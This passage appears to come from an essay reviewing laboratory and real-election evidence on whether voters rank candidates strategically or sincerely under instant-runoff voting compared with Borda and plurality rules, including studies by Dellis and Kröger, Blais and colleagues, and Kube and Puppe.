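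Only two of the 104 participants cast an optimal ballot on all 12 first tries. Participants averaged 170 seconds per IRV ballot and 81 seconds per Borda ballot. Dellis still lists the study on his website as a working paper, now titled *The Effect of Complexity on Voting Behavior*.

### Voting by rule of thumb

Real voters have to guess how others will vote. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, ran an experiment closer to that situation, with 734 participants in France and Canada. They placed five candidates on a left-right line from 0 to 20 and gave each participant a position on it. Each participant earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between her position and the winner's. Groups of 21 or 63 people held four elections in a row under each voting rule and saw the candidates' scores after each one.

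Under plurality, people quickly learned to vote strategically. Sincere voting explained 69% of votes in the first election but 45% in the fourth, when 80% of votes went to whichever of the two leading candidates the voter preferred. Under approval voting, Laslier's leader rule predicted 87% of decisions.

Participants had more trouble with two-round elections. A voter at position 7, for example, earns 19 if the moderate-left candidate wins, 17 for the centrist and 13 for the moderate right. The centrist would win any second round he reached, while a second round between the two moderates would be a toss-up, worth an average of 16 to her. She should therefore vote for the centrist, but 80% of participants in this position, or in the matching one on the right, voted for their favorite. Participants abandoned candidates with no chance, but then chose the one they liked best among the three strongest,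 without thinking ahead to the second round.

Voters also abandon their favorites when they may not need to. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory*, voters concentrated on a few candidates about as much under a two-round system as under plurality, even when sincere voting would have been stable with two rounds. *Dancing with Donald* (2019) reports a survey on the 2016 US presidential candidates in which about 20% of respondents gave their hypothetical first-round vote to someone other than the candidate they had ranked first.

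Blais and colleagues tried IRV, which they called the single transferable vote, in only four sessions. They compared the candidates on each ballot in pairs and found 300 of 2,986 pairs in the wrong order. They concluded that people vote sincerely when strategy is too hard to work out.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Four sessions of 21 people, each voting four times, produced 336 ballots, so the average ballot had almost one reversed pair. A voter who swaps her top two candidates out of five still ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly, so this measure counts her as 90% sincere. A few careless people may have made most of the reversals while nearly everyone else voted sincerely, but if the reversals were spread evenly, most ballots were insincere. Dellis and Kröger note that an average of one swap per ballot would fit the habit they observed.

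The centrist lost all 16 of these elections, although he would have beaten any other candidate head-to-head. As with Begich in Alaska, a majority preferred him to the winner and could have elected him by ranking him first. The participants had four attempts and never did so, but the experimenters had banned them from talking to each other. Blais and colleagues didn't calculate optimal ballots for this rule, so we can't tell whether any voter could have gained by acting alone.

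### Borda with and without the other ballots

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested how much it matters whether a voter knows the other ballots or only the other voters' preferences. Their 144 participants voted in committees of three on four options under the Borda count. In each committee, one member knew what the other two preferred. If everyone voted sincerely, her second choice would beat her favorite by 10 points to 9. By ranking her second choice last, she could elect her favorite and earn €1.50 more.

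In half of the committees, the informed member also saw the other two ballots before voting. When she could use them to improve the result, she did so about half the time, similar to the rate at which participants in Canada found the optimal Borda ballot. When she knew only the others' preferences, 11% to 17% of ballots would have elected her favorite.

Many of the rest did the opposite of burying, and 47% ranked their second choice first. One participant explained, "I wanted to avoid receiving only my third- or fourth-highest alternative". Her worry was reasonable, because the burying ballot would give her favorite 9 points and two other options 8 each, so one unexpected vote could elect her third choice. The swapped ballot would give her second choice a three-point lead. Unexpected votes did occur, as a quarter of the uninformed members voted insincerely for no obvious reason.

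Kube and Puppe think their figure of one-half is an upper limit on manipulation in real elections, because nothing could be simpler than voting last in a committee of three. That may be true for people acting alone with little at stake. But the participants saw the results only at the end of the experiment, so they could not learn from them, and a campaign can tell thousands of supporters exactly how to rank the candidates.

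Kube and Puppe also suspect that people who have taken the trouble to come to a laboratory dislike doing the obvious thing. This could have inflated the number of insincere ballots in Dellis and Kröger's experiment too, where submitting A-B-C-D 24 times would have felt like doing nothing.

### Evidence from real elections

*Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) describes research on how common strategic voting is under IRV as "virtually nonexistent" apart from laboratory experiments. Researchers have the ballots from many real elections, but they can't tell which are sincere without a survey of the same voters.

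Ballots can still show that too few people voted strategically to change a result. In Alaska's August 2022 election, any Palin supporters who ranked Begich first to stop Peltola were too few to succeed.

Australia has the longest experience with IRV, and voters there must rank every candidate for the House of Representatives. Parties hand out how-to-vote cards with a complete recommended ranking. Blais and colleagues suggest that this saves voters from thinking about strategy, which fits their finding that people don't work out a strategy for themselves. But a voter who copies a card is following the party's strategy, so her ballot is poor evidence that she is either honest or calculating.

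The cards are also unlikely to produce much compromising. A party puts its own candidate first, so its advice concerns only the lower rankings, which count if that candidate is eliminated. To produce a compromise in the first example electorate, A's party would have to tell some of its own supporters to rank B first, and few parties would do that. New York's cross-endorsements in 2025 also concerned only the lower rankings.

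Voters also don't seem to gather the information that strategy under IRV requires. Ntounias (2022) expected ranked ballots to make people look up more about the candidates, especially those from other parties, and tested this in a survey experiment with American adults. The ballots didn't change how participants searched. Voters deciding whether to compromise would need to know even more, such as who would win each possible final round.

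### Does a complicated count make people honest?

Campaigners for IRV promise that voters can rank candidates honestly. Some scholars have argued that voters do so because the method is too complex for them to work out how to vote strategically.

Dellis and Kröger's results support the first half of this argument much more than the second. With three candidates, the share of optimal ballots was 16 points lower under IRV than under Borda, but the share of ballots that were sincere and not optimal was only 6 points higher. With four candidates, IRV didn't raise that share at all. Across both rules, going from three candidates to four cut the share of optimal ballots by 18 points. Ballots that were neither optimal nor sincere accounted for nearly all of that drop, so voters who couldn't find the best ranking mostly made some mistake other than ranking sincerely.

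Missing information explains honest voting better than complexity does. In a further experiment by Kube and Puppe, nobody knew anyone else's preferences, and 81% of people in the role that had previously been informed voted sincerely, compared with 31% when that role had the information. The Borda count was equally complicated in both cases. Missing information also fits the behavior of Blais and colleagues' participants, who saw only part of what they needed to predict an IRV count.

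A sincere IRV ballot is also usually a good one. Eggers and Nowacki found that voters can expect to gain much less from strategy under IRV than under plurality, so a voter who ranks honestly may have no reason to change. A few people may also dislike lying. Dellis and Kröger asked participants whether lying is ever justified, and those most willing to accept lying cast fewer sincere ballots under IRV.

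Why voters rank honestly affects how long they would keep doing so. If they are honest because the calculation is hard, a campaign can change their behavior with a leaflet that does the calculation for them. Such a leaflet would have less effect if they are honest because the gain from strategic ranking is small and uncertain. The experiments suggest that both reasons are partly true, but none of them tested the effect of a leaflet.

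### Do only skilled voters profit?

Dellis and Kröger cite research on real elections showing that some groups, such as wealthy people, are better than others at voting strategically. That supports Satterthwaite's complaint about skill.

In their own experiment, IRV gave participants more equal earnings than Borda did. The standard deviation of average earnings was $1.88 under IRV and $5.54 under Borda. This is partly because skill was worth less under IRV, where perfect play earned only $4.63 more than random ranking, compared with $11.73 more under Borda. Skill still mattered under IRV, as participants with a graduate degree were more likely to find an optimal ballot, while their scores on a numeracy test and the time they spent thinking made no difference. Since 41% of the participants had a graduate degree, the experiment provides little evidence about voters with less schooling.

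In real elections, filling in the ballot correctly may be a bigger problem than strategy. *More chances fewer problems revisiting ranked choice voting error* (2026) compares New York City's ballot records from 2021 and 2025. Far fewer ballots were void in 2025, which suggests that voters had become used to the method. Districts with lower levels of education still had more errors, although the gap had narrowed. In *Casting multiple votes is easy for voters but ranking causes issues*, Institute H21 also expects practice to reduce such mistakes, but takes Australia's invalid votes as a sign that they won't go away.

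Voting strategically under IRV gives a voter a small chance of a somewhat better result, and only if she has good polls. A voter who accidentally gives two candidates the same rank can lose her vote altogether.
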